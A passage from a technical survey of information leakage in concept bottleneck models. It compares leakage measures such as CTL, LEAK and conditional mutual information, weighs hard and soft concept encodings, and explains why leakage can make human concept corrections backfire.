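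The concept list was deliberately incomplete. The robots' feet come in ten varieties, and pointed feet count towards one of the robot types. The list named only the six varieties in the training set, as if its writer had seen only those robots. In the test set, 40% of the robots had feet of other varieties. All the foot concepts were false for these robots, so the ground-truth concept values couldn't show whether their feet were pointed.

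| Model | Basis of the prediction | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | predicted concepts | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | a mixture of two vectors per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | a vector with random variation per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | the image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The figures come from a single training run of each model, so they can't establish a ranking, especially between the CEM and ProbCBM. Those two models also pass vectors to their label predictors. The scores don't cover these vectors if they were computed from the concept probabilities, and they are subject to the problem of dimensions if they were computed from the vectors.

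ECBM, an energy-based model, has the lowest scores. It learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together, then searches for the combination that fits best. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute its near-zero scores to its predicting the label from the image and not from its concepts. Storing information about the label in the concepts would therefore do little to improve its predictions. Poor concept learning may also have contributed, since it lowers the CTL as well. A researcher who chose the model with the least leakage would pick the one whose concepts explain its predictions least. The test that Debot and Marra use for side channels, which compares the predictions with and without the extra path, would be a better guide here.

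The standard CBM has a positive CTL even though independent training does not encourage leakage. This may be because the detector for a listed variety of pointed feet still responds slightly when a robot has an unlisted pointed variety, and that response reveals something about the robot's type.

This model doesn't seem to benefit from the extra information. When Skirzyński and colleagues rounded its predicted concepts to 0 or 1, its accuracy on the affected robots changed by 0.0 points. The CTL measures the extra information a concept contains, whether or not the label predictor uses it.

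Like Moreau and colleagues' loss, the CTL misses information that appears only when several concepts are combined, and the ICL doesn't detect it either. If the decimals of two concepts acted as independent coin tosses whose XOR was the label, both scores would be 0, even though the two concepts together would determine the label. Only a measure computed on the whole bottleneck at once would detect this.

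## Measuring leakage in the bottleneck as a whole

A constructed example shows how two learned concepts could hide a label in this way. Suppose half the birds of every species in the park are male, and the task is to predict a bird's sex $y$, which is 1 for males and 0 for females. The model has two concepts, red wing and pointed beak, and neither is related to sex. The photograph also contains a random bit $r$, which is 1 if the bird faces left and 0 if it faces right. The encoder hides $r$ in the decimals of the wing concept and $r$ XOR $y$ in the decimals of the beak concept. Birds with a red wing and a pointed beak then get these values:

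| Bird | $r$ | $r$ XOR $y$ | Wing concept | Beak concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female facing right | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Male facing right | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Female facing left | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male facing left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A wing value of 0.9 is equally common in males and females, and so is a beak value of 0.9. The two values also vary independently of each other, so the CTL, the ICL and the oracle impurity score are all 0. But the values are equal for every female and different for every male, so anyone who compares them can tell the sex with certainty. The chain rule gives the same result in bits:

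$$I(\hat{c}_1,\hat{c}_2;y \mid c) = I(\hat{c}_1;y \mid c) + I(\hat{c}_2;y \mid \hat{c}_1,c) = 0 + 1 = 1$$

This model also counts as free of leakage under the definitions of task and interconcept leakage that Espinosa Zarlenga uses, because they compare each learned concept separately with its true value. His condition for benign leakage considers all the remainders together, so it would detect the extra bit.

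Joint training is unlikely to produce this exact code, because storing the sex directly in one concept would be simpler, but a milder version is more plausible. Suppose a model has 101 concepts unrelated to sex, and the decimals of each one independently predict the sex with 55% accuracy. Each concept then has a CTL of only 0.007, and so does the model, because its score is the average of the concepts' scores. But a majority vote of the 101 predictions gives the right sex about 84% of the time.

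### Information beyond the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage for the whole bottleneck as

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c},c)$$

where $\hat{c}$ and $c$ are now the complete lists of learned and true concepts.

To estimate the two terms, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together. Each classifier assigns a probability to the correct label of every test example, and the average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the estimated entropy. In the constructed example, the first classifier can do no better than assign each sex a probability of 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the second assigns 0.95 to the correct sex every time, the entropy is 0.07 bits, and the estimated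 leakage is 0.93 bits.

The probabilities have to be well calibrated: a classifier should be right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 90%. Suppose the second classifier is right 90% of the time but always assigns its answer a probability of 0.999. Its overconfident mistakes raise the estimated entropy to 0.998 bits, so the leakage seems to be almost 0. If it assigned 0.9 instead, the entropy would be 0.47 bits and the leakage 0.53. Makonnen and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a constant to correct its confidence without changing its answers. In this case the constant would be about 3.1.

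Even a calibrated classifier may miss a pattern in its inputs. The leakage estimate is too low if the classifier with the learned concepts misses one, and too high if the classifier with only the true concepts does, because the other classifier may then extract information that the true concepts already contained.

### Tests with a known source of leakage

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on data in which they could control the leakage. Each example has $d$ random features $x$. The true concepts depend on the first $b$ features and the leakage on the rest:

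$$c_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(Ax + \epsilon)_j\big), \qquad \hat{c} = \sigma\big(Ax + Bx + \epsilon'\big)$$

The matrix $A$ mixes the first $b$ features at random, $B$ does the same with the other $d-b$, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are noise. A small random network then computes the probabilities of five labels from the true concepts and the leaked part, $Bx$. As $b$ grows, fewer features can leak, so the estimate should fall.

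They used 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts, and two levels of noise. For each combination, they tried 30 values of $b$ and averaged five runs. In almost all cases, the estimate fell as $b$ grew. It was steadier with more examples and less noise.

The decline was clearer with 2,500 features than with 500. The design of the test may explain much of this, because $b$ had to lie between $k$ and $d-k$, where $k$ is the number of concepts. With 200 concepts, the share of features available for leakage could only vary between 60% and 40% when there were 500 features, but between 92% and 8% when there were 2,500, so the estimate could fall much further. The same limits could also explain why estimates based on 500 features were closer to expectations when there were fewer concepts.

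Estimated leakage was generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a larger bottleneck allows a model to represent the true concepts more faithfully. But the formula above produced the concepts in this test, so no model learned them. Another possible explanation is that the second classifier misses more of the leakage with 200 concepts because it has 400 inputs instead of 100.

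The choice of classifier also made a large difference to the estimates. True leakage can't be negative, but an estimate can be if the extra inputs make the second classifier worse on new examples. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, was the steadiest. Its estimates fell consistently and were rarely negative, although they fluctuated somewhat with high noise and many concepts. A neural network with one hidden layer worked reasonably well at low noise but became erratic at high noise. A random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, did worst, often giving negative estimates that hardly changed with the actual leakage. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to its poor probability estimates and its tendency to overfit.

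These tests show that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that it has the right size. An estimate that was always half the true leakage would have passed. XGBoost's advantage may not extend to every kind of leakage. A tree chooses each split for its immediate benefit, and in the constructed example no first split helps. With only two concepts, the tree would soon find the pattern anyway, but it could easily miss two informative concepts among a hundred others.

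In a preliminary test, Makonnen and colleagues also trained joint CBMs with soft concepts on the synthetic data. Estimated leakage fell as the concept weight $\lambda$ rose, as one would expect, and was lower overall than in the fully synthetic tests. They haven't tested the measure on real images.

### Where conditioning on the true concepts misleads

Because both classifiers receive the true concepts, the encoder's errors can't cancel out leakage as they can in the CTL.

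But the measure can't exceed $H(y \mid c)$, so if the true concepts determine the label, it is 0 whatever information the decimals contain. In the soft 3dshapes model that lost most of its accuracy after corrections, the true concepts determined the label almost perfectly. $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$ must therefore have been close to 0, although the CTL and ICL detected the model's leakage. The measure would similarly miss leakage on CUB with all 112 concepts, because CUB's labels are class-level.

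Errors in the concept labels have the opposite effect. Suppose the task is again to identify the four species, and annotators record the wrong wing colour for one photograph in ten, but the encoder always identifies it correctly. The learned concept then provides 0.47 bits of information about the species that the recorded label doesn't. The measure counts these bits as leakage, even though the learned concept contains only the wing colour.

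Makonnen and colleagues propose dividing the leakage by $I(x;y \mid c)$, the information about the label that the concepts leave out. This would need a third classifier that also receives the input. In the constructed example, the ratio would be 1 because the decimals supply all the missing information. A ratio of 1 is the worst possible result for someone who wants to remove leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga's sufficiency condition requires it.

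### The LEAK score

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by testing whether concepts that should reveal little about the label reveal more than they should. Their LEAK score extends earlier tests, which used only irrelevant concepts, to the whole bottleneck in four steps.

1. Sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest correlation.
2. Take the first $\ell$ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the learned values and one from the true values.
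3. Subtract the F1 score of the second classifier from that of the first. The result is $\text{gap}_\ell$.
4. Repeat this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, replace negative gaps with 0, and average:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k \cdot Z}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

The constant $Z$ is the average amount by which the true concepts' F1 score falls short of 1, so the highest possible LEAK score is 1. Suppose that with one, two and three concepts, the true values reach F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the learned values reach 0.7, 0.7 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05, and they average 0.1 once the negative gap is set to 0. $Z$ is 0.33, so LEAK is 0.1 / 0.33, or about 0.30.

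On the constructed example, LEAK would be 0 apart from sampling error. The classifiers are linear support vector machines, which weight and add up the concept values. Since neither value varies with the sex, the best weight for both is 0. Debole and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a linear layer may be unable to extract information that one concept holds about another in nonlinear form. A flexible classifier would detect the pattern once both concepts were included. With a chance F1 of 0.5, the gaps would then be 0 and 0.5, which gives a LEAK of 0.5.

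The score works better on the milder version of the example, because a linear classifier can add up 101 weak hints. Its result could also be more relevant for a CBM with a linear label predictor, which couldn't use the XOR pattern either.

Debole and colleagues compared a standard CBM with models that learn their concepts from foundation models. "LLaVA labels" is a CBM trained on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in 3dshapes, predict a person's recorded gender in CelebA, and identify the bird species in CUB.

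| LEAK | 3dshapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The individual gaps contain more information than the average. The standard CBM and LaBo have almost the same score on CelebA, but LaBo leaks a little in every concept, while most of the standard CBM's leakage comes from a few, such as "big lips" and "bald". All the models had a positive gap on CelebA even when the classifiers received all 39 concepts. Debole and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck contains information beyond the full set of true concepts, such as writing in the picture that correlates with the label.

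The score of 0.99 may have a simpler cause. LLaVA's prompt for each concept first stated the class of the image. On CelebA, LLaVA therefore received the person's gender before the question about, for example, a moustache. Its answers could reflect the label as well as the photograph, and the CBM would learn to reproduce them.

Like the CTL, LEAK subtracts lost information from leaked information, so badly learned concepts can hide leakage. This makes LaBo's score of 0.01 on CUB hard to interpret, because its label F1 was only 0.27. Conditioning on the true concepts avoids this problem. LEAK's normalisation can also exaggerate small differences. If the gap is 0.04 at every step, LEAK is 0.08 when the true concepts average an F1 of 0.50, and 0.40 when they average 0.90.

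The order of the concepts matters too, because leakage in the first of CelebA's 39 concepts can affect all 39 gaps, while leakage in the last can affect only one. A correlation coefficient only makes sense if the label has two values or a meaningful order. With 200 bird species, the sorting would depend on how someone had numbered them, unless each species was treated separately.

### Contributions from irrelevant concepts

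In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) use "leakage" for a different problem, in which irrelevant information supports a decision. Their metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC), measures how much a model's decisions depend on concepts that are irrelevant to the answer. For example, an ordinary CBM might classify a photograph as a cat partly because of the concept "side doors".

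In a linear label predictor, for example, a concept's contribution to a class score is its value times its weight. If "fur" adds 2.0 to the score for "cat", "whiskers" adds 1.5 and "side doors" adds 0.5, the one irrelevant concept, "side doors", supplies one eighth of the total. This calculation needs a trained label predictor and a decision about which concepts are relevant to which class. That decision can change the result considerably, for instance if "grass" counts as relevant to rabbits.

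Schoen and colleagues used ICC to compare bottleneck designs, training strategies and ways of reaching the decision. They report that models using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision can match the best image classifiers on commonly used datasets. If this holds generally, designers can remove concepts like "side doors" without losing accuracy.

In the constructed example, wing and beak are irrelevant to sex, so any contribution they make should count as leakage. A flexible label predictor can use both values to identify the sex, while a linear one would give them no weight. Contributions therefore measure the irrelevant information the label predictor uses, whereas $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$ also includes information it ignores.

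A contribution score for whole concepts can miss extra information inside a relevant concept. A bone spur is relevant to whether a patient needs surgery, so its contribution would count as legitimate even if the decimals in its predicted value came from a mark the hospital printed on the x-ray. Restricting a model to relevant concepts doesn't solve this problem, and may push the model to encode more of the other information in those concepts.

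### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what a researcher wants to find out:

| Question | Measure | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the learned concepts add about the label beyond all the true ones? | $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$ | concept and task labels, two well-calibrated classifiers |
| Do weakly related concepts predict the label better than they should? | LEAK | concept and task labels, two linear classifiers for each subset |
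| Do decisions depend on concepts that have nothing to do with the answer? | ICC | a judgement of relevance, a trained label predictor |
| Which single concept or pair contains extra information? | CTL and ICL | concept and task labels, an estimator of mutual information |

If the concept set is complete, the first measure has nothing to detect, and the CTL and LEAK are more useful. If concepts are missing, a researcher could estimate $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$ once with linear classifiers and once with flexible ones. A much higher second estimate would suggest that the bottleneck contains information about the label that a flexible label predictor could use but a linear one couldn't.

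## Whether yes-or-no concepts stop leakage, and what they cost

If an encoder passes on only 0s and 1s, it has no decimals in which to store a bird's sex. Many researchers therefore treat hard concepts as free of leakage, provided that the two parts of the model are trained independently. Makonnen and colleagues credit this recommendation to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*

Hard concepts also limit how much information can pass through the bottleneck, since $k$ binary concepts can carry at most $k$ bits. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* calls this an "ad-hoc Information Bottleneck". The limit is loose for most real models. Identifying one of CUB's 200 species takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, while 112 binary concepts can carry up to 112 bits. The limit also doesn't restrict what the information is about, so a single binary concept could encode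 a bird's sex instead of its wing colour.

### Leakage through mistakes

Suppose that half the birds in the park are male, half have a red wing, and the two properties are unrelated. Males have brighter plumage, so the encoder sometimes mistakes a male's brown wing for a red one, or a female's dull red wing for a brown one. It misreads one bird in ten, always in one of these two ways:

| Bird | Number | Predicted "red wing" | Predicted "no red wing" |
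|---|---|---|---|
| Male, red wing | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Male, no red wing | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Female, red wing | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Female, no red wing | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The true wing colour gives no information about the sex. But the encoder predicts a red wing for 30 of the 50 males and only 20 of the 50 females, so someone who guesses "male" whenever it predicts a red wing will be right 60% of the time. In bits,

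$$I(\hat{c};y) = 1 - H(0.6) = 1 - 0.97 = 0.03$$

The true concept carries 0 bits, so this meets Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of task leakage even though the model passes on only 0s and 1s. Someone who also knows the true wing colour gains 0.11 bits because they can recognise the mistakes. For example, a brown-winged bird that the model predicts is "red" must be male.

One concept leaks little information, but a majority vote of 101 such concepts whose errors are independent would predict sex correctly about 98% of the time.

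Rounding therefore removes the information in the decimals but not the information in the mistakes. Independent training also helps. The encoder is trained without the sex labels, so training doesn't encourage mistakes that reveal the sex, although they can still happen by accident, as they do here. The label predictor is trained on true wing colours, which are unrelated to sex, so it learns to ignore the wing. The 0.03 bits are still in the bottleneck but don't affect the prediction. A label predictor trained on the encoder's rounded output would learn to use them.

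This protection is incomplete when the concept is relevant to the task. Suppose 60% of males and 40% of females have a red wing. The rule "red means male" is right 60% of the time on the true wing colours. If the encoder again misreads one bird in ten, always as the colour more common for its sex, the rule is right 70% of the time. The model is then more accurate than the true concepts allow, even though the label predictor learned the rule from them alone.

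Such leakage seems to be small when encoders are accurate. In tests by Lockhart and colleagues, for example, thresholding reduced accuracy to chance where the concepts were useless. Leakage could matter more on CUB, where an encoder that gets 3% of 112 concepts wrong makes three or four mistakes per photograph. If it makes similar mistakes for all birds of one species, those mistakes could help identify the species.

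### Random concepts and a fixed matrix

In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also argue that hard CBMs leak, but they use a different kind of evidence. They cite the random-plane experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from 55.8% with one hard concept to 78.3% with 100.

Those hard values appear to be the true sides of the planes rather than rounded predictions from an encoder. If so, they can't contain information beyond the concepts' true values, and the test doesn't show leakage as defined here. The example of the misread wings is better evidence that hard concepts can leak.

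The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, SupCBM, uses concepts on two levels. GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class, such as a beak, and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". For every training image, CLIP selects the two descriptions of each part that fit best, so the image gets ten concept labels. SupCBM has no trained label predictor. It uses a fixed matrix in which $\mathcal{I}_{i,j}$ is 1 if concept $i$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the score for class $j$ is

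$$l_j = \sum_i c_i\,\mathcal{I}_{i,j}$$

Suppose species A has the concepts "red wing" and "pointed beak", and species B has "red wing" and "short beak". The red-wing value adds the same amount to both species' scores, whether it is 0.9 or 0.8, so its decimals can't help distinguish them. A trained label predictor, however, could give that value different weights for A and B.

But the matrix doesn't stop leakage through the concepts that the species don't share. The values $c_i$ are probabilities, so SupCBM is a soft model, and the class labels help to train its encoder. If species A usually appears in front of water, the encoder can raise the probability of "pointed beak" whenever it detects water. The fixed sum also creates a new problem when one class has all of another's concepts plus some of its own. The class with more concepts always gets the higher score, because a sigmoid never returns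 exactly 0.

SupCBM reached 85.98% accuracy on CUB and 70.11% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.41% and 70.10% for a classifier that used the image features directly. To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts from trained models and measured how quickly accuracy fell. They assumed that a model with less leakage would lose accuracy faster, and SupCBM's fell fastest. However, a fast decline shows only that the model depends on a few concepts. A model that used the leaky red-wing concept to identify all four species would do extremely well on this test, because removing that concept would leave it with no information for telling the species apart.

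### Two reasons why hard models lose accuracy

Independent training can lower accuracy because the encoder and the label predictor can't adjust to each other, as Makonnen and colleagues note. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez attribute the accuracy gap between hard and soft models to two further problems. Concepts may be missing, or the encoder may ignore connections between concepts.

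To see the second problem, suppose only species A and D live in the park, so every bird has either both a red wing and a pointed beak or neither. If a photograph is too blurred to tell the two species apart, an ordinary encoder assigns each concept a probability of 0.5. The hard model of Havasi and colleagues draws 200 sets of 0s and 1s from these probabilities, runs the label predictor on each set and averages the answers. About half the sets will describe a bird that doesn't exist in this park, with only one of the two properties.

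Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in order and uses each drawn value to predict the next:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

If it draws "red wing", it then predicts "pointed beak" with near certainty, so almost every set describes a bird that exists.

Averaging weakens the claim that hard models receive no information from the decimals. A red-wing probability of 0.9 produces a red wing in about 180 of 200 sets, and a probability of 0.8 produces one in about 160, so the two photographs can get different label probabilities. The main protection is that the label predictor was trained on true concepts, so it never learned what such differences might indicate.

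Havasi and colleagues tested the models on CUB and on hospital records, where the task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15. For the records, they defined 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", that determine the score. In this table, a photograph or record counts towards concept accuracy only if all its concepts are right:

| Model | Records: concepts | Records: label | CUB: concepts | CUB: label |
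|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model had the highest concept accuracy on both datasets, and its label accuracy was close to or above that of the best soft model. The 0.1% in the fourth row is the share of examples on which all 112 concepts were right. Even a model with 94% accuracy on each concept would get the same result if its mistakes were independent.

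The CUB figures don't isolate the effect of hard concepts. The independent soft model and the ordinary hard model train their encoders with the same concept loss, so rounding can't explain why the soft model gets all concepts right for 48.1% of photographs and the hard model for 68.0%. A more likely reason is that the soft models trained for 60 passes over the data and the hard one for 150. The hard models also had a two-layer label predictor, while the soft ones had a linear one. On the hospital records, the independent soft model and the ordinary hard model both trained for 20 passes and had the same concept accuracy, 38.7%.

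To make up for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed binary values, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for CUB. When they withheld some concepts, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of a joint soft model. They also trained a small network to estimate the unnamed values from the named concepts alone. A user can switch to these estimates when a prediction must depend only on named concepts, but accuracy then falls to that of a model without a side channel.

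They used the same network to estimate their completeness score. On CUB, the estimate reached 1 while adding more true concepts still improved label accuracy. This can happen when a bird's belly is hidden in the photograph. The belly's colour may identify the species, but the input doesn't contain it, so leaving that concept out doesn't lower the score.

These additions make training slower. At the reported speeds, training on CUB took about 53 minutes for the soft models, about 2 hours for the hard one and about 4.6 hours for the autoregressive one. On the hospital records, training took 8 minutes for a soft model and about 2.6 hours for an autoregressive one with a side channel.

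### Stochastic models

The autoregressive encoder is also slow to run because it must predict concepts one after another. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) replaces this sequence of predictions with a single normal distribution over all the concept logits. For each image, the encoder predicts the mean logits and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together. The model then draws logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities, and draws a 0 or 1 for each concept.

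The covariance lets one correction update other concepts. Suppose the red-wing logit has a mean of −1 and the pointed-beak logit a mean of −0.5, both with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If a birdwatcher's correction raises the wing logit to 1, the mean beak logit rises by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, to 1.1, which raises the probability of a pointed beak from about 0.38 to 0.75.

The percentile rule of Koh and colleagues can weaken a prediction that was already correct. If the wing logit is 5 and the 95th percentile is 4, confirming the red wing lowers the logit and shifts the beak prediction in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore search for a value on the correct side of the prediction but within its 99% confidence region. Marcou and colleagues, who extended the method to unnamed residuals, went back to percentiles, so a correct confirmation could also shift their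 residuals in the wrong direction.

The next table compares the version that uses a separate covariance matrix for each image to three other models. Calibration error is the typical gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often the concept is present.

| Model | CUB: label accuracy | CUB: calibration error | CIFAR-10: label accuracy | CIFAR-10: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
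| Hard CBM, joint | 67.72% | 2.44% | 69.73% | 4.93% |
| CEM | 69.60% | 3.25% | 72.24% | 7.11% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 69.24% | 2.73% | 68.88% | 6.07% |
| Stochastic CBM | 69.87% | 1.85% | 71.66% | 2.22% |

The stochastic model matched or beat the other hard models and had the best-calibrated probabilities. The autoregressive model took 15 times as long to make predictions. On CIFAR-10, it was also less accurate than the simpler joint model, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute to its independent training. The stochastic model's main drawback is its covariance matrix. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the encoder has to predict this matrix in addition to the expected values. The matrix has 6,328 separate entries for 112 concepts and about 400,000 for the 892 concepts that Vandenhirtz and colleagues used on CIFAR-100.

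Vandenhirtz and colleagues use binary values to prevent leakage, but they train the encoder and label predictor jointly. The encoder can therefore learn to make mistakes that reduce the task loss, such as predicting a red wing more often for males. This incentive is much weaker than the one to use decimals. If the encoder misreads one wing in ten in a way that indicates the bird's sex, the concept loss rises by at least 0.11, while the task loss falls by only 0.02 if the label predictor receives a single draw. The total loss falls only if the concept weight $\lambda$ is below about 0.18, compared with about 12 for the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 in the bone-spur example. Vandenhirtz and colleagues weighted both losses equally, so these mistakes wouldn't have lowered the total loss in their model, but they would at the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for CUB.

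### Soft values only where hard ones fail

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow leakage only in marked places. They use a decision tree as the label predictor and build it in three steps.

1. Train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts and require a minimum number of examples in each leaf, the end point of a path.
2. For each leaf, try to split the examples further with the encoder's probabilities for the concepts already used on that path. Keep the same minimum size, so that a new split can't result from a looser limit.
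3. Attach the successful splits to the original tree, so that a user can see which paths depend on probabilities.

All training examples in a leaf have the same true values for the concepts on their path, so any improvement in step 2 must come from information that those values don't contain. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure this leaked information as information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the label. Suppose a leaf contains 50 birds of species A and 50 of species B, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A split on the red-wing probability produces one group with 45 of A and 15 of B and another with 5 of A and 35 of B. The average uncertainty falls to 0.70 bits, so the split uses 0.30 bits of leaked information.

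On CUB with only 45 concepts, the hard tree couldn't distinguish the red-bellied woodpecker from the red-headed woodpecker. The extended tree separated them by the encoder's probability that the breast has a solid pattern, which was below 70% for red-bellied woodpeckers and higher for red-headed ones. A birdwatcher can check whether this rule makes sense.

They also tested the method on handwritten digits described by properties such as length and thickness, and on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict whether a patient would recover or die. These are the task accuracies:

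| Label predictor | Digits | CUB, 45 concepts | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
| Hard tree with soft splits, sequential | 49.62% | 47.39% | 82.05% |
| Soft tree throughout, sequential | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |
| Hard tree with soft splits, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 83.16% | 56.55% | 82.55% |

When the encoder was trained sequentially, restricting the soft values kept only about a tenth of the 9 points that a fully soft tree gained on CUB. Joint training greatly raised accuracy on the digits, but concept accuracy fell from 89.94% to 83.38%. On a smaller version of the digits task, one path reached 57.7% accuracy with 0.23 bits of leakage when the encoder was trained sequentially, and 80.7% with 0.97 bits when it was trained jointly.

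The marked splits don't reveal leakage through concept errors, because at test time an image with a mispredicted concept follows a different path through the part of the tree that uses yes-or-no concepts. The merged tree can also become too large to inspect as a whole, although a user can still examine individual paths.

### Uncertainty as an argument for soft concepts

A hard concept discards the encoder's uncertainty. Suppose the encoder assigns a probability of 0.55 to the red wing and 0.95 to the pointed beak. After rounding both to 1, the model returns species A, just as it would for a clear photograph. A birdwatcher would want to know that the wing colour was nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

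A hard model can show a person the probability of a concept without passing it to the label predictor. For example, it can display 0.55 next to "red wing: yes" and still pass on a 1. Vandenhirtz and colleagues use these probabilities to decide which concept a person should check first, starting with the one closest to 0.5. On CUB, this improved accuracy considerably faster than correcting concepts at random.

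The prediction can also reflect doubt without soft inputs. If the model samples yes-or-no values for the wing and the beak separately and averages the resulting predictions, as the hard model of Havasi and colleagues does, it gives A a probability of 0.52, C 0.43, B 0.03 and D 0.02, so the user can see that C is almost as likely as A.

The strongest reason to give the label predictor soft values is that the encoder's uncertainty can itself be a clue to the label, in which case averaging over draws isn't enough. The two woodpeckers have the same true values for every concept the hard tree can use, so a label predictor trained on those values can't distinguish them on any draw. Only a label predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities can learn that a less certain breast pattern suggests a red-bellied woodpecker.

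It applies only if the probabilities reflect uncertainty. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate their sequential encoder's probabilities but not their joint encoder's, because the task loss has shaped the joint encoder's probabilities so that they no longer represent its confidence. The CEM's higher calibration errors are consistent with this concern, although a jointly trained hard model was better calibrated than the autoregressive one.

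### Choosing an encoding

Hard concepts with an independently trained label predictor are the best choice when people must be able to trace each decision to named concepts and the true concepts predict the label well. If the concepts are correlated, an autoregressive or stochastic encoder can recover some of the accuracy lost by using hard concepts. Designers should still compare the model's accuracy with that of the same label predictor given true concepts. If the model does better, the errors in its predicted concepts are probably leaking information about the label.

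Soft concepts are justified when the encoder's uncertainty helps predict the label, as with the woodpeckers. The encoder should then be trained separately from the task and calibrated, and a mixed tree can show which decisions depend on the probabilities. Joint training is harder to justify this way. It suits uses where accuracy matters most, but users shouldn't read the resulting concept values as confidence.

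The argument from uncertainty is not a reason to prefer logits to probabilities. Logits may be easier to train with, so they are useful mainly when a few points of accuracy matter more than a readable bottleneck.

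## Whether leakage makes human corrections backfire

A correction backfires if a person enters the true value of a concept and the prediction gets worse. This can happen when the correction erases leaked information. Suppose a model's only concept is a leaky "red wing", with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for species A to D. Its label predictor returns A above 0.85, B from 0.5 to 0.85, C from 0.15 to 0.5 and D below 0.15, so it identifies every bird. If a birdwatcher then enters the true wing colour of each bird, A and B both get 1 and C and D both get 0. The model now labels every B as A and every C as D. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every wing prediction was already on the correct side of 0.5.

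A correction can also create a combination of values that never appeared in the label predictor's training data. Suppose only species A and D live in the park, and the encoder misses both the red wing and the pointed beak in a dark photograph of A. If the birdwatcher corrects only the wing, the label predictor receives a red wing without a pointed beak. No training example had this combination, so the predictor's answer could be anything.

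Side channels prevent a correction from erasing the information they carry, but they make unfamiliar combinations of concept values and activations more likely. A birdwatcher who corrects a concept can't edit the side channel's unnamed activations, so they keep the information they held before. However, those activations may have been useful only in combination with the concept's old value.

### What to enter for "yes"

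For logit concepts, the result of a correction also depends on which number stands for "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits for "yes" and the 5th for "no". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that this rule has no sound basis. To predict the species given a red wing, one should average the model's answers over the logits that red-winged birds actually get:

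$$p(\hat{y} \mid c_j = 1, x) = \iint p(\hat{y} \mid z_j, z_{\setminus j})\; p(z_j \mid c_j = 1)\; p(z_{\setminus j} \mid x)\; dz_j\, dz_{\setminus j}$$

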